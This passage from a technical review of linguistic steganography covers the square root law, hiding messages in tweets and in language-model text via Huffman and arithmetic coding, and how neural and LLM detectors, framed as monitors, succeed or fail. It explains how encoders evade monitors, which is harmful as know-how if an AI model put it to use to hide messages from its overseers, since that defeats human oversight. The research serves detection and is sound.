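| Tweets sent | Tweets with payload | Unusual wordings if innocent | Unusual wordings with payload | Excess, in standard deviations |
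|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 200 | 80 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 400 | 80 | 120 | 5 |

A sender who posts 400 tweets instead of 100 can hide 200 bits instead of 100 at the same risk of detection. But hiding data in all 400 tweets doubles the excess to five standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance.

The total divergence, D, also sets a minimum for any detector's combined error rates. By a standard inequality used in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021), the false positive rate and the share of stego cases missed must add up to at least 1 − √(D/2), with D calculated using natural logarithms. For the sender who hides 100 bits in 400 tweets, D is about 0.74, so the two rates must add up to at least 39% if unusual wordings are the only trace.

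Under the formal law, if the payload grows faster than √n as n increases without limit, some detector eventually becomes as accurate as the monitor likes. If the payload grows more slowly, every detector ends up close to guessing. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves this for covers made of independent random bits and describes an extension to sources where each element depends on the one before it. Language has longer-range dependencies, so experiments matter too. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports close agreement with the law for three ways of hiding messages in images and four detectors.

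Wilson and Ker (2016), in *Avoiding detection on twitter*, found the same pattern in text, using automatic CoverTweet and batches of 20 to 200 tweets. As the batches got larger, detection improved if the total payload grew in proportion to the number of tweets, and got worse if the payload stayed constant. If the payload grew with the square root of the number of tweets, detection stayed about the same, apart from a slight decline that the theory also predicts for the efficient code they assumed.

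### What pooling depends on

The argument requires a statistical difference that persists from one text to the next. Pooling texts doesn't help against a perfect scheme, which leaves no such difference. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* notes that the safe payload then grows in direct proportion to the number of covers, but considers perfect schemes unlikely for complex covers such as digital media.

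The monitor must also know which texts come from the same sender. Wilson points out that an encoder could use several Twitter accounts. In the example above, 100 stego tweets mixed with 9,900 innocent tweets from other people would add ten unusual wordings to an expected 2,000, and chance alone moves that count by about 40.

Innocent habits also persist across tweets, which is a more awkward problem. Suppose an innocent writer uses unusual wordings in 25% of tweets instead of 20%. That makes 100 unusual wordings in 400 tweets, as many as the sender who hid 200 bits. Collecting more tweets makes this writer look guiltier, unless the monitor knows how the writer normally writes. Wilson's detector coped with differences between previously unseen users, perhaps because the paraphrase measurements compare each tweet with other ways of wording it and so depend less on personal style.

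The square root law can fail when the monitor is unsure what is normal. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, study a sender who hides a message in a communication channel's noise. If everyone knows the noise level exactly, the safe payload grows with √n. If they know only the range it falls in, the payload can grow in proportion to n, because the monitor cannot distinguish a hidden message from a noisier channel. Their model is far simpler than language, but a monitor who is unsure of a writer's habits faces a similar difficulty.

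The monitor also needs a fairly good idea of what stego texts look like. Human-filtered tweets take a lot of work to produce, so Wilson and colleagues trained the detector on automatic tweets and tested it on human-filtered ones. It did not work reliably, and accuracy fell as the batches grew. They left the reason open, but one possible explanation is a badly placed threshold. Suppose automatic rewording raises some measurement by ten points on average, and human-filtered rewording raises it by three. A detector trained on automatic tweets will put its threshold near five. Single tweets vary so much that some human-filtered ones will cross the threshold by chance. Pooling reduces this variation, so nearly all averages over 100 human-filtered tweets will fall below the threshold, and the detector will miss them.

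### How the encoder can respond

Every change adds evidence, so an encoder can protect itself by changing fewer tweets and choosing the least conspicuous changes. Wilson and Ker examined how much this would help, using a code related to the matrix coding used with synonyms. The code spreads the payload over a whole set of tweets, so the encoder can choose which ones to alter. It can also send unsuitable tweets unchanged, avoiding the suspicious gap that discarding them would leave.

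They simulated a perfect code instead of building one, so their results show the best an encoder could achieve with this approach. They compared four ways of estimating how conspicuous a change is: whether the tweet changes at all, how many words change, how much less probable the tweet becomes, and how much the detector's measurements of it change. They retrained the detector on tweets produced with each method, so the monitor could respond too.

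With the crudest method, which only minimises the number of altered tweets, the automatic version had to change just 8% of tweets to hide an average of one bit per tweet. This raised the detector's error rate on batches of 1,000 tweets from 5% to 22%. Changes chosen using the detector's own measurements were the hardest to detect. Detection still improved as batches grew, but more slowly.

Spreading the payload thinly also helped the sender avoid detection. The detector's error rate in batches of 100 was 28% when the encoder could use every tweet, and 24% when the same payload had to fit into a random quarter of them. Against Ker's simple count, however, filling a few covers completely was the better choice, so the best strategy depends on the detector and the code.

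Human-filtered tweets were essentially undetectable until the batches reached 50 or 100 tweets. The detector had so few training examples that its failure may be weak evidence of what a better-trained one could do. Wilson tried to make up for the shortage by training on the plentiful automatic tweets, but at one bit per tweet the detector did little better than guessing on human-filtered ones. Either the code or the mismatch between the two kinds of tweets could explain that result.

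Another experiment suggests that some wordings are much easier to detect than others, even when a person has approved them all as fluent. Wilson reversed the method so that the encoder picked the most conspicuous of the approved wordings, and the detector's error rate in batches of 50 fell to 16%.

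## What traces does a message leave in text written by a language model?

An encoder that writes the whole text, unlike T-Lex and CoverTweet, can put part of the payload into every word, but it also gives the monitor more to measure. Such programs are older than neural language models, and the first ones were easy to detect.

### Grammars, templates and Markov chains

In 1992 Peter Wayner described *mimic functions*, which turn a payload into text that imitates the statistics or the grammar of ordinary writing. Nechta and Fionov illustrate the grammatical kind with a tiny grammar in which every sentence starts with "She" or "He", continues with "likes" or "hates", and ends with "milk" or "apples". Each choice encodes one bit, so the payload 101 becomes "He likes apples". NICETEXT, which Mark Chapman and George Davida published in 1997, and a similar program called Texto produce longer texts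 from sentence patterns and word lists. Markov-chain generators choose each word according to what followed the preceding words in a sample of real writing.

The resulting text looks like language but usually means nothing. A reader would notice quickly, but a monitor with thousands of messages needs a program. *A Statistical Algorithm for Linguistic Steganography Detection Based on Distribution of Words* (2008), from Chen's group, describes one that ignores meaning and measures how words are distributed through a text. On a mixture of ordinary writing and text from NICETEXT, Texto and a Markov-chain generator, it correctly classified 87.39% of 5 kB segments (about 800 words) and 99.57% of 40 kB segments (6,000 to 7,000 words).

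Later detectors needed much less text. Nechta and Fionov list accuracies above 99% for NICETEXT and Texto on segments of only 400 bytes, about 70 words. The detector for Texto uses a file compressor, which saves space by reusing patterns from earlier in the file. The monitor appends the suspicious text to a file of ordinary writing and to a separate file of known stego text, then compares how much each compressed file grows. For example, a text of 50 units that adds 45 to the first file and only 20 to the second is more like the stego text. Markov-chain text was harder to detect, with 84.4% accuracy at 400 bytes and 99.5% at 5 kB, perhaps because its short word sequences come from real writing.

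### A payload in the choice of each word

In *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs* (2017), Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki replaced the grammar with a neural network trained on tweets and emails to predict the next word. They split its vocabulary at random into bins of equal size. With four bins, each bin stands for two bits. The next two bits of the payload select a bin, and the network supplies the most likely word in it. In their example, the payload 10 00 01 10 11 becomes "I am attaching an NDA". The bins are the secret key, and the receiver uses them to turn the words back into bits.

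The payload determines which bin the encoder uses, regardless of how likely the words in that bin are. Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, give the example "It is on top", after which "of" is overwhelmingly likely. With eight bins, the encoder can use the one containing "of" only one time in eight, and otherwise it must write another word. A monitor who has the network can notice how rarely the network's most likely word appears, even without knowing the bins.

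Fang and colleagues measured the damage by *perplexity*. A word's surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives it, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise. A perplexity of 100 means that the words are, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely words. The tweet network's perplexity rose from 135 without a payload to 833 at three bits per word. Adding the ten most common words to every bin lowered it to 477, but because those words carried no payload, the rate fell to about 1.5 bits per word.

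*RNN-Stega* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses the network's probabilities to match words with bits. At each step, the encoder lists the most likely next words and assigns each a string of bits. The fixed-length code gives every listed word the same number of bits, while the variable-length code is a Huffman code, as in the soup example.

Suppose the model offers four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. To build the Huffman code, the encoder joins the two least likely tokens into a group with probability 0.2, joins that group to the second token, and joins the result to the first. The four tokens get the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. With a random payload, they appear with frequencies 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, because the code replaces each probability with a power of one half.

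In *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) avoided the rounding by running *arithmetic coding*, a compression method, in reverse. The encoder reads the whole payload as one binary fraction between 0 and 1, so a payload that begins with 1101 lies between 0.8125 and 0.875. It then divides the line from 0 to 1 among the four tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The first token gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5, the second from 0.5 to 0.8, the third from 0.8 to 0.95 and the fourth the rest. The payload falls in the third stretch, so the encoder writes the third token, divides that stretch by the probabilities for the following token, and continues. A random fraction lands in a stretch of width 0.15 exactly 15% of the time, which is how often the model would have chosen that token.

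The table compares these codes, assuming the model produces the same four probabilities at every step. Evidence is the average log-likelihood ratio per token of stego text, in bits.

| How the encoder picks a token | Token frequencies | Payload per token | Perplexity | Evidence per token | Tokens for 10 bits of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no payload | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | none suffices |
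| One-bit blocks, top two tokens | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 2.6 | 0.37 | 27 |
| Two-bit blocks, all four tokens | 25% each | 2 | 5.5 | 0.45 | 22 |
| Huffman code | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 1.75 | 3.5 | 0.067 | 150 |
| Arithmetic coding | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 1.65 | 3.1 | almost 0 | impractically many |

### How fast the evidence adds up

For the Huffman code, the evidence per token is

0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.5) + 0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.3) + 0.125 · log₂(0.125/0.15) + 0.125 · log₂(0.125/0.05) ≈ 0.067 bits.

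This is the KL divergence of the encoder's frequencies from the model's. It averages over stego texts, whereas the soup example averaged over cover texts.

As in the soup example, only the least likely token points to a hidden message. Each time it appears, it adds 1.32 bits of evidence, while the second and third tokens each subtract 0.26 bits. A monitor who knows the model, the prompt and the code can add up this evidence, and it reaches 10 bits after about 150 tokens on average. At that point the text is 1,024 times as likely to come from the encoder as from the model alone. By then the encoder has sent about 260 bits of its message, enough for 33 characters of plain text at eight bits each.

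The total varies a good deal by chance. After 150 tokens, stego texts average 10 bits with a standard deviation of 6, while the model's innocent texts average about −8 with a standard deviation of 4. Roughly half of the stego texts are above 10 bits by then, and close to nine in ten are after 300 tokens. A threshold of 10 bits has a false positive rate of at most one in 1,024, because the encoder is at least 1,024 times as likely as the model by itself to produce any text above it.

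A real model's word probabilities change from step to step. Dai and Cai examined 2,000 steps of text from the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Averaged over the model's own choices, the divergence was 0.12 bits per token for a Huffman code. It was 0.7 bits for eight bins, even when the encoder picked a word at random within a bin instead of taking the most likely one. Most of the Huffman values were near zero, but a second cluster lay near the maximum of one bit.

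That cluster comes from steps at which the model is nearly certain. Every string in a Huffman code has at least one bit, so no token can appear more than half the time. If the model gives "of" a probability of 95%, the encoder writes something else at least half the time instead of 5% of the time. One such step yields at least 1.2 bits of evidence on average, the same amount as 18 tokens in the worked example. Dai and Cai proposed an encoder that hides nothing at these steps and waits for a more suitable one.

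*Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (Shen, Ji and Han, 2020) compared the codes on a larger version of GPT-2. The table gives the results for payloads made from Reddit comments; the other three sources gave similar divergences. The last column is 10 bits divided by the divergence.

| Code | Payload per token | Divergence per token | Tokens for 10 bits of evidence |
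|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bins | 3.0 | 2.66 | 4 |
| Huffman, 8 candidate tokens | 2.4 | 1.02 | 10 |
| Huffman, 128 candidate tokens | 4.2 | 0.42 | 24 |
| Arithmetic, 900 candidate tokens | 4.4 | 0.15 | 67 |
| Arithmetic, adjustable number of candidates | 4.9 | 0.11 | 92 |

The Huffman encoder with 8 candidates hides less data than the one with 128, yet it is easier to detect. It uses only the model's eight most probable tokens at each step, while the model alone would often produce others.

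The short list of candidates also explains the remaining divergence of arithmetic coding. Shen and colleagues give several reasons for using a short list: rare tokens make a text less fluent, the computer has limited precision, and a long list slows the encoder down. The divergence disappears if innocent texts in the channel come from the same model with the same cut-off. When Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2's entire vocabulary, the divergence was about 0.00000006 bits. If that figure is per token, the monitor would need some 170 million tokens to gather 10 bits. Later schemes, such as the one in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), are designed to preserve the model's distribution exactly.

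### When the monitor does not know the model, prompt or code

Not knowing the code hinders the monitor least. With 16 candidate codes, the monitor can compute the likelihood ratio for each and take the average. If one of the codes is right, the average is at least a sixteenth of the correct ratio, so the monitor loses at most four bits of evidence. To make up for a four-bit loss, the monitor needs 14 bits of evidence for the right code instead of 10, which takes about 210 tokens in the worked example instead of 150. A monitor with no candidate codes can still check whether tokens appear as often as the model predicts, but it needs more text because it has to allow for every kind of deviation.

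An unknown prompt is more dangerous because it can make ordinary text appear to hide a message. The encoder and the receiver share the prompt, but the monitor may have to guess it. Suppose the true probabilities are still 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, but the monitor's guess gives 36%, 34%, 20% and 10%. The Huffman code is the same in both cases. The evidence for a hidden message in ordinary text falls by an average of 0.052 bits per token with the right prompt, but rises by 0.018 bits with the wrong one, crossing the 10-bit threshold after about 550 tokens on average. The guarantee of at most one false alarm in 1,024 no longer holds, and false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer.

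A wrong model causes the same kind of error. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021) assumes that the monitor normally lacks the encoder's model and suggests training a substitute on innocent texts. In one experiment, a network trained on 10,000 film reviews gave clearly different perplexities to cover and stego texts, but an untrained network of the same design did not. However, people wrote the cover texts and a network wrote the stego texts, so the difference may not have come from the payload. Trained neural detectors learn from examples of both kinds of text instead of calculating each token's evidence, but their results have the same ambiguity.

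### Fluent text can be statistically odd

A stego text can be detectable because its perplexity is too low. *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* (2018) equates a smaller perplexity with closer agreement between the generated text and the training text, but the four-token example contradicts this. One-bit blocks have a perplexity of 2.6, lower than the 3.1 of the model's own random draws, yet they give the monitor more than five times as much evidence per token as the Huffman code. The model picks its third or fourth choice 20% of the time, and an encoder that never does so produces text that is too predictable.

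Changes that make a stego text read better can move it further from the statistics of human writing. In *VAE-Stega*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) called this conflict between perceptual and statistical imperceptibility the Psic effect.

In *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) rebuilt earlier encoders, trained them on film reviews, and found the same conflict. They measured how far the stego reviews were from real ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of the KL divergence that compares each of two distributions with their average. To estimate it, they trained one copy of GPT-2 on real reviews and another on stego reviews.

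| Encoder | Payload per word | Perplexity | Distance from real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-Stega | 2.0 | 10.2 | 0.303 |
| RNN-Stega | 2.7 | 12.8 | 0.268 |
| RNN-Stega | 3.4 | 17.0 | 0.227 |
| VAE-Stega | 2.0 | 9.7 | 0.345 |
| VAE-Stega | 2.6 | 12.4 | 0.313 |
| VAE-Stega | 3.2 | 16.3 | 0.300 |

For both encoders, the texts with the largest payload and the highest perplexity were the closest to real reviews. This is probably because these encoders choose from fewer words when they hide less, which is also what made the Huffman encoder with eight candidates so easy to detect. *A Generation-based Text Steganography by Maintaining Consistency of Probability Distribution* (2021) likewise attributes the problem to candidate lists that contain only high-probability words.

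Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of how well a text reads. One of the VAE-Stega reviews that Lin and colleagues print contains "the music and the music, the music, music of all the actors". After a few repetitions, a model can easily predict another "music", which keeps the perplexity down even though the sentence reads badly. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) warns that aiming for low perplexity can produce bland or repetitive text, and that a higher value sometimes just reflects more varied choices. A monitor who uses perplexity should therefore be suspicious of values that are either unusually low or unusually high for the source.

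The encoder setting that produces the most convincing text for human readers can differ from the one that does best on statistical tests. Ziegler and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a generated sentence was a likely continuation of a news article. At one bit per word, the workers accepted sentences from both Huffman and arithmetic coding about as often as the real next sentence. For arithmetic coding, this required sharpening the model's probabilities to make likely words even likelier. The arithmetic encoder's output matched the model's statistics most closely at about four bits per word, but readers found those sentences less convincing.

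Reading quality and statistical closeness to human text don't always conflict. Lin and colleagues built an encoder on Llama 2, a more capable model, and put two real reviews in each prompt as examples. Both qualities declined as the payload rose from 1.9 to 3.4 bits per word. Perplexity rose from 8.8 to 45, and the distance from real reviews rose slightly, from 0.179 to 0.186. Lin and colleagues caution against comparing such figures between different encoders, so the direction of the change is better evidence than the low values.

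### Unfinished sentences and other giveaways

A simple encoder stops when it runs out of payload, which can be in the middle of a sentence. Arithmetic coding, for instance, stops as soon as the tokens determine the message. One sample text from Ziegler and colleagues ends with "even that is disputed by k". In *Detecting Steganography* (2018), a follow-up to the work of Fang and colleagues, Lagarde reports that people and classifiers easily recognise unfinished tweets. Lagarde's encoder therefore adds words from an extra bin until the tweet is complete, and the receiver ignores them. In 2026, Yan and colleagues still list abrupt endings among nine open challenges.

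A monitor can look for texts that end mid-sentence without knowing the model, the prompt or the code. But texts with no hidden message can also break off, for example when a chatbot reaches its length limit. An unfinished sentence is therefore evidence only if other texts from the same source normally end properly.

Other traces come from how the encoder's designers prepared its training data. Fang and colleagues' original encoder wrote only in lower case, which Lagarde considered easy to detect. It could also produce tweets marked as retweets, and Fang and colleagues noted that anyone could check whether the original tweet existed. Lagarde suspected that tweet length was another clue, but limiting all tweets to 120 characters lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two percentage points.

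Lagarde also trained a classifier on tweets that the network had written without any payload, which helps separate the traces of the message from those of the network. The classifier flagged 66% of these tweets, compared with 80% of the stego tweets from the least detectable encoder. Overall accuracy rose by much less, from 66.6% without a payload to 69.7% with one. Half of the tweets were real, so the share of real tweets flagged must also have risen, from about 33% to 41%. The classifier was therefore mostly recognising the network's way of writing rather than the effect of a message.

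## How accurate are neural detectors, and what do they detect?

A monitor who knows the encoder's model, prompt and code can calculate the evidence for a hidden message token by token. Most monitors lack at least one of the three, so researchers have turned to neural networks. The researchers label a collection of texts as cover or stego, train a network to separate the two groups, and test it on texts that were not in the training set. Nobody has to decide in advance what to measure, but the network may rely on any consistent difference between the groups, including one that has nothing to do with the payload. Lagarde's classifier, for instance, flagged most of the machine-written tweets that carried no message.

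### Networks that learn word patterns

A convolutional network detects short patterns of neighbouring words. *TS-CNN* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2018) presented an early detector of this kind for generated text. Its network represents each word by 400 numbers, which it adjusts during training. Filters then slide along the text, each covering one, two or three words at a time. A two-word filter scores every pair of neighbouring words by multiplying their 800 numbers by 800 learned weights and adding up the results. The network has 128 filters of each width and averages each filter's scores over the whole text. A final layer combines the 384 averages into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the text if that number reaches 0.5.

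The researchers tested the network on imitation classical Chinese poetry from a generator that Luo and Huang published in 2017. For each embedding rate, they trained it on 3,500 poems with a payload and 3,500 without, and tested it on 500 of each. (For generated text, the embedding rate usually means the payload's size as a share of the bits needed to store the text.) At a rate of 5%, accuracy was between 81.5% and 92.9%, depending on the length of the poems and the version of the network. At 25%, it was at least 98.6%. At the lowest rate, an older detector based on perplexity did little better than guessing.

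Recurrent networks can relate words that are further apart. TS-RNN, from 2019, processes a text one word at a time, both forwards and backwards, and updates a list of numbers that summarises the words so far. Its designers noticed that hiding a message distorts the probability of each word given the words before it, and they used the network to detect that distortion.

In 2021 Hanzhou Wu's group turned texts into graphs instead. Each word is a node, linked to the words associated with it. The network repeatedly updates the numbers for each word using those of the words it is linked to, so that each node's numbers represent the word in its context.

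Later detectors start from a language model already trained on ordinary text. BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, gives the same word different numbers in different sentences. In 2020, Zou and colleagues passed these numbers to a recurrent network and added an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the most informative words. Other papers call this detector LSTMATT. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* used less computation by training a small recurrent network first to predict or reconstruct ordinary text, then to detect hidden messages.

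Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) compare these designs in *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research*. The table gives each design's accuracy on film reviews when the encoder was RNN-Stega with its Huffman code.

| Detector | 1 bit per word | 2 bits per word | 3 bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (TS-RNN, 2019) | 94.7% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Convolutional (Wen, 2019) | 94.9% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
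| Graph (Wu, 2021) | 95.2% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Pre-trained recurrent (Yi, 2021) | 96.4% | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| BERT with recurrent layers (LSTMATT, 2020) | 97.0% | 96.6% | 92.9% |

The best and worst of these designs are only about two percentage points apart at one bit per word. The program that writes the stego text makes a much larger difference. RNN-Stega used a small recurrent network. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained TS-RNN to detect film reviews written by GPT-2, and the detector's accuracy was 81.2% against a Huffman code and 72.2% against arithmetic coding. The scores above 90% therefore come from tests on text written by much weaker models, and are a poor guide to detection of current encoders.

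### Language models as detectors

A large language model can classify a text without being trained for the task if the prompt includes a few labelled examples. In an early study, researchers gave ChatGPT up to 32 examples and asked whether a new sentence was steganographic. Bai and colleagues list ChatGPT's scores with 32 examples alongside their own. On film reviews with arithmetic coding, it was right 66.6% of the time. It caught 93% of the stego reviews, but the reported precision implies that it also flagged about 60% of the human ones. On tweets with a Huffman code, its accuracy was 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing.

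Bai and colleagues got much better results by training the model. They used two open models, Llama and Bloomz, each with about seven billion parameters. They gave the model a sentence, asked whether it was steganographic, and trained it to write the right answer. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small number of new ones. For Llama, that meant training about four million parameters, or 0.06% of the total, while BERT has about 110 million parameters in all.

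For each kind of text, the researchers took 10,000 sentences by human writers and 10,000 stego sentences by a copy of GPT-2 trained on similar writing, and used 60% of them for training. They repeated this with Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping. The last of these sorts the possible next words into groups of nearly equal total probability, uses the payload to select a group and draws a word from it. The table shows Llama's accuracy after training and the best result from an earlier neural detector in the same test.

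| Text and code | Best earlier detector | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, arithmetic | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| Film reviews, Huffman | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| Film reviews, grouping | 73.1% | 89.2% |
| News, arithmetic | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Tweets, arithmetic | 68.3% | 79.3% |

Without training, Llama scored close to 50% everywhere. After training, it was more accurate on longer sentences. It was right on fewer than 80% of sentences with under ten tokens, on at least 90% of those with more than 20, and on all of those with more than 70. Very short texts are hard for anyone to classify. The tweets that Bai and colleagues print include "Lol" and "Yay", both written by people, and the detector flagged "Yay".

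When the prompt contained only the sentence and the answer had to be 0 or 1, Bloomz classified every tweet the same way, while Llama stayed at about 80%. When the possible answers were "stega" and "cover", neither model produced usable output, perhaps because "cover" has too many everyday meanings.

*STLC-KG*, a 2025 detector by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, adds outside knowledge to a language model to catch sentences that read well but make no sense. It looks up the words of each text in ConceptNet, a database of over 28 million statements about how everyday concepts relate. A graph network processes the related concepts, while ChatGLM2, a model with 6.2 billion parameters, processes the text.

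GPT-2 generated the stego texts, which carried about 3.5 to 3.9 bits per word. With arithmetic coding, detection accuracy was 77.0% on tweets, 84.8% on film reviews and 85.7% on news. Without the database, the language model scored 75.0%, 82.7% and 83.9%, so the database added only about two percentage points.

### Why recognising machine writing is enough to score well

Yan and colleagues describe how researchers usually build a test. The cover texts are sentences from a collection such as IMDB film reviews. To make the stego texts, researchers give the beginnings of those sentences to a language model, which continues them while hiding a payload. The stego texts therefore differ from the cover texts in two ways, because they all contain a payload and all come from a machine. A detector can score highly by using either difference.

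Suppose a detector can recognise GPT-2's writing but cannot detect hidden messages. It flags 90% of GPT-2's texts, with or without a payload, and 10% of human texts. In the usual test, where the innocent texts are written by humans, its accuracy is 90%. If the innocent texts also come from GPT-2, it flags 90% of both groups, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

Several published results suggest that real detectors work largely in this way. The clearest evidence comes from Discop, a scheme designed to produce text with the same distribution as the model's ordinary output. Bai and colleagues trained a general-purpose version of their Llama detector and tested it on film reviews generated with Discop. It flagged 76% of them and 5% of the human reviews, for an accuracy of 85.4%. If Discop works as designed, the payload leaves no detectable trace in the text, so the detector must have been recognising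 features typical of GPT-2's output or of the settings the researchers used.

The small differences in accuracy between codes support the same conclusion. Huffman coding usually leaves a much larger trace than arithmetic coding, as the divergences measured on GPT-2 showed. Yet the trained Llama detector scored 91.0% against one and 89.4% against the other, so most of its accuracy evidently came from something both kinds of text had in common.

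A larger payload does not always make detection easier. Every detector in the first table became less accurate against RNN-Stega as the payload grew from one bit per word to three. At low payloads, RNN-Stega chooses words from a short list of candidates, which makes its text unusually predictable, but a program that picked words at random from the same list would produce similar text without hiding anything. By contrast, TS-RNN's accuracy against the random bins of Fang and colleagues rose from 91.0% to 97.3% over the same range. Bins force the encoder to use less suitable words as the payload grows.

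Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors that their detector finds to the random data hidden in the text. Their examples include a shift from "was walking" to "will see" and a sentence in which Steve Jobs presents the iPhone 5, which Apple launched after his death. But a model as weak as GPT-2 makes such mistakes even when it hides nothing. Bai and colleagues conclude that their detector measures how fluent and sensible a text is, and found that it tended to miss short, very fluent stego texts. A stronger model makes fewer errors for such a detector to find, whether or not it is hiding a message.

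A network can also use simpler cues, such as sentence length. In the news collection of Bai and colleagues, human sentences averaged 23.1 tokens and stego sentences between 24.4 and 26.1.

The usual test is still fair for some monitors. If everyone else on a channel writes their own messages, machine-written text is itself suspicious, and a detector that recognises it is useful even if it can't tell whether the text has a payload. Such a detector is no use to a monitor whose innocent senders also write with language models, or who is inspecting a language model's output.

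### Comparing a model with itself

To find out whether a detector responds to the payload, researchers need cover texts that the same model wrote from the same prompts without hiding a message. Both sets of texts must also be generated with the same number of candidate tokens and match in length and in how they end.

The poems of Yang, Wei and colleagues show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. The same generator wrote the cover texts and the poems with hidden messages. Without a payload, the first word determined the whole poem, whereas with a payload the generator chose among several candidates for each word. The detector may have learned only to distinguish fixed choices from varied ones, and ordinary random sampling also produces varied ones. The fixed choices also limited the generator to 4,000 different cover poems per format, one for each possible starting point.

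*STEAD* (2026) used a better control, because its innocent texts were random samples from the same model that hid the messages. That model is a diffusion language model, which fills in words at many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Three neural detectors, including LSTMATT, had error rates between 49.0% and 50.7%, which is no better than guessing. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* reports that detectors based on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, were also right about half the time.

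The figures for LSTMATT on film reviews make a striking series.

| Encoder | Cover texts | Accuracy of LSTMATT |
|---|---|---|
| RNN-Stega, Huffman code, 1 bit per word | Human | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 with arithmetic coding | Human | 74.4% |
| *STEAD* | Same model without a payload | about 50% |

The encoder changes from row to row, so the drop from 74% to 50% doesn't measure the effect of the covers alone. An old detector's failure to find a message is also weak evidence that the message is hard to detect, and all three detectors in the *STEAD* test date from 2019 or 2020. Both 2026 encoders preserve the model's distribution by design. For such schemes, the main evidence is the mathematical argument, and an experiment mainly checks for mistakes in the program.

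A same-model test is more informative to a monitor when the encoder is imperfect, because there is then something to detect. Dimgba and Williams (2026) ran such a test in *STEGOGUARD-LM* on two chat models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters. They collected 160 ordinary answers to 20 prompts on ten topics. The answers were about 64 or 256 tokens long, and all ended with a complete sentence.

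The researchers then hid messages in three ways. In *rank encoding*, a secret key divides the model's eight most likely next tokens into two groups, and the next bit of the message determines which group the encoder chooses from. The encoder hides one bit in every token and writes a new answer to the same prompt, equal in length to the original. The second method swaps synonyms in the original answer and hides only one to four bits in total. The third inserts invisible characters. All three methods worked on 104 of the answers, which gave the researchers matched sets to compare.

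Their detector uses the prompt and the answer but has no access to the model that wrote the answer. Two smaller language models provide ten measurements of how probable the answer's words are. Another five measurements compare the two models' results, and two concern meaning, such as whether the answer addresses the prompt. A logistic regression produces the score using a simple formula that weighs the measurements and adds them up. The researchers tested the detector on each of ten topics after training it on the other nine.

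The detector's AUC was 0.986 for rank encoding and 0.725 for synonym swaps. At a threshold strict enough to flag only one of the 104 ordinary answers, it caught 51 of the 104 rank-encoded answers and one of the 104 with swapped synonyms. Training a separate detector for synonym swaps raised the AUC only to 0.738, so knowing which method to look for hardly helped.

These results show that a detector can find a payload without relying on the difference between human and machine writing. But rank encoding is a crude code. It ignores how the model divides its probability between the two groups, much as random bins do, and it leaves a trace in nearly every token. The synonym result is closer to the case of a short message that changes very little. Dimgba and Williams add that a detector's ability to tell human from machine text does not prove that it can find payloads.

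Across all the hiding methods, the measurements of word probability alone performed almost as well as all 17 measurements together, with an AUC of 0.891 compared with 0.897. This agrees with the theory, in which the trace of a generated message is a shift in how often the encoder uses likely and unlikely words. A monitor without the encoder's model can apparently detect part of that shift using another model. This may have been easier here because one of the two smaller models belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as one of the models that wrote the text.

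### New topics, sources and encoders

A detector in use will have to classify texts unlike those in its training data, a problem called cover-source mismatch. New topics alone need not reduce accuracy much. Dimgba and Williams obtained their AUC of 0.986 on topics absent from the training data, but they used the same two chat models and the same hiding methods in training and testing.

Bai and colleagues tested larger changes. They trained their general-purpose Llama detector on film reviews with arithmetic coding, tweets with Huffman coding, and the same numbers of human texts from both sources. They then tried it on other combinations.

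| Source | In the training data? | Arithmetic | Huffman | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Yes, with arithmetic coding | 94.1% | 89.3% | 92.3% |
| Film reviews, second collection | No | 94.4% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| News | No | 81.0% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| Tweets | Yes, with Huffman coding | 77.7% | 80.1% | 78.5% |
| Commonsense, another collection | No | 74.3% | 76.9% | 73.2% |

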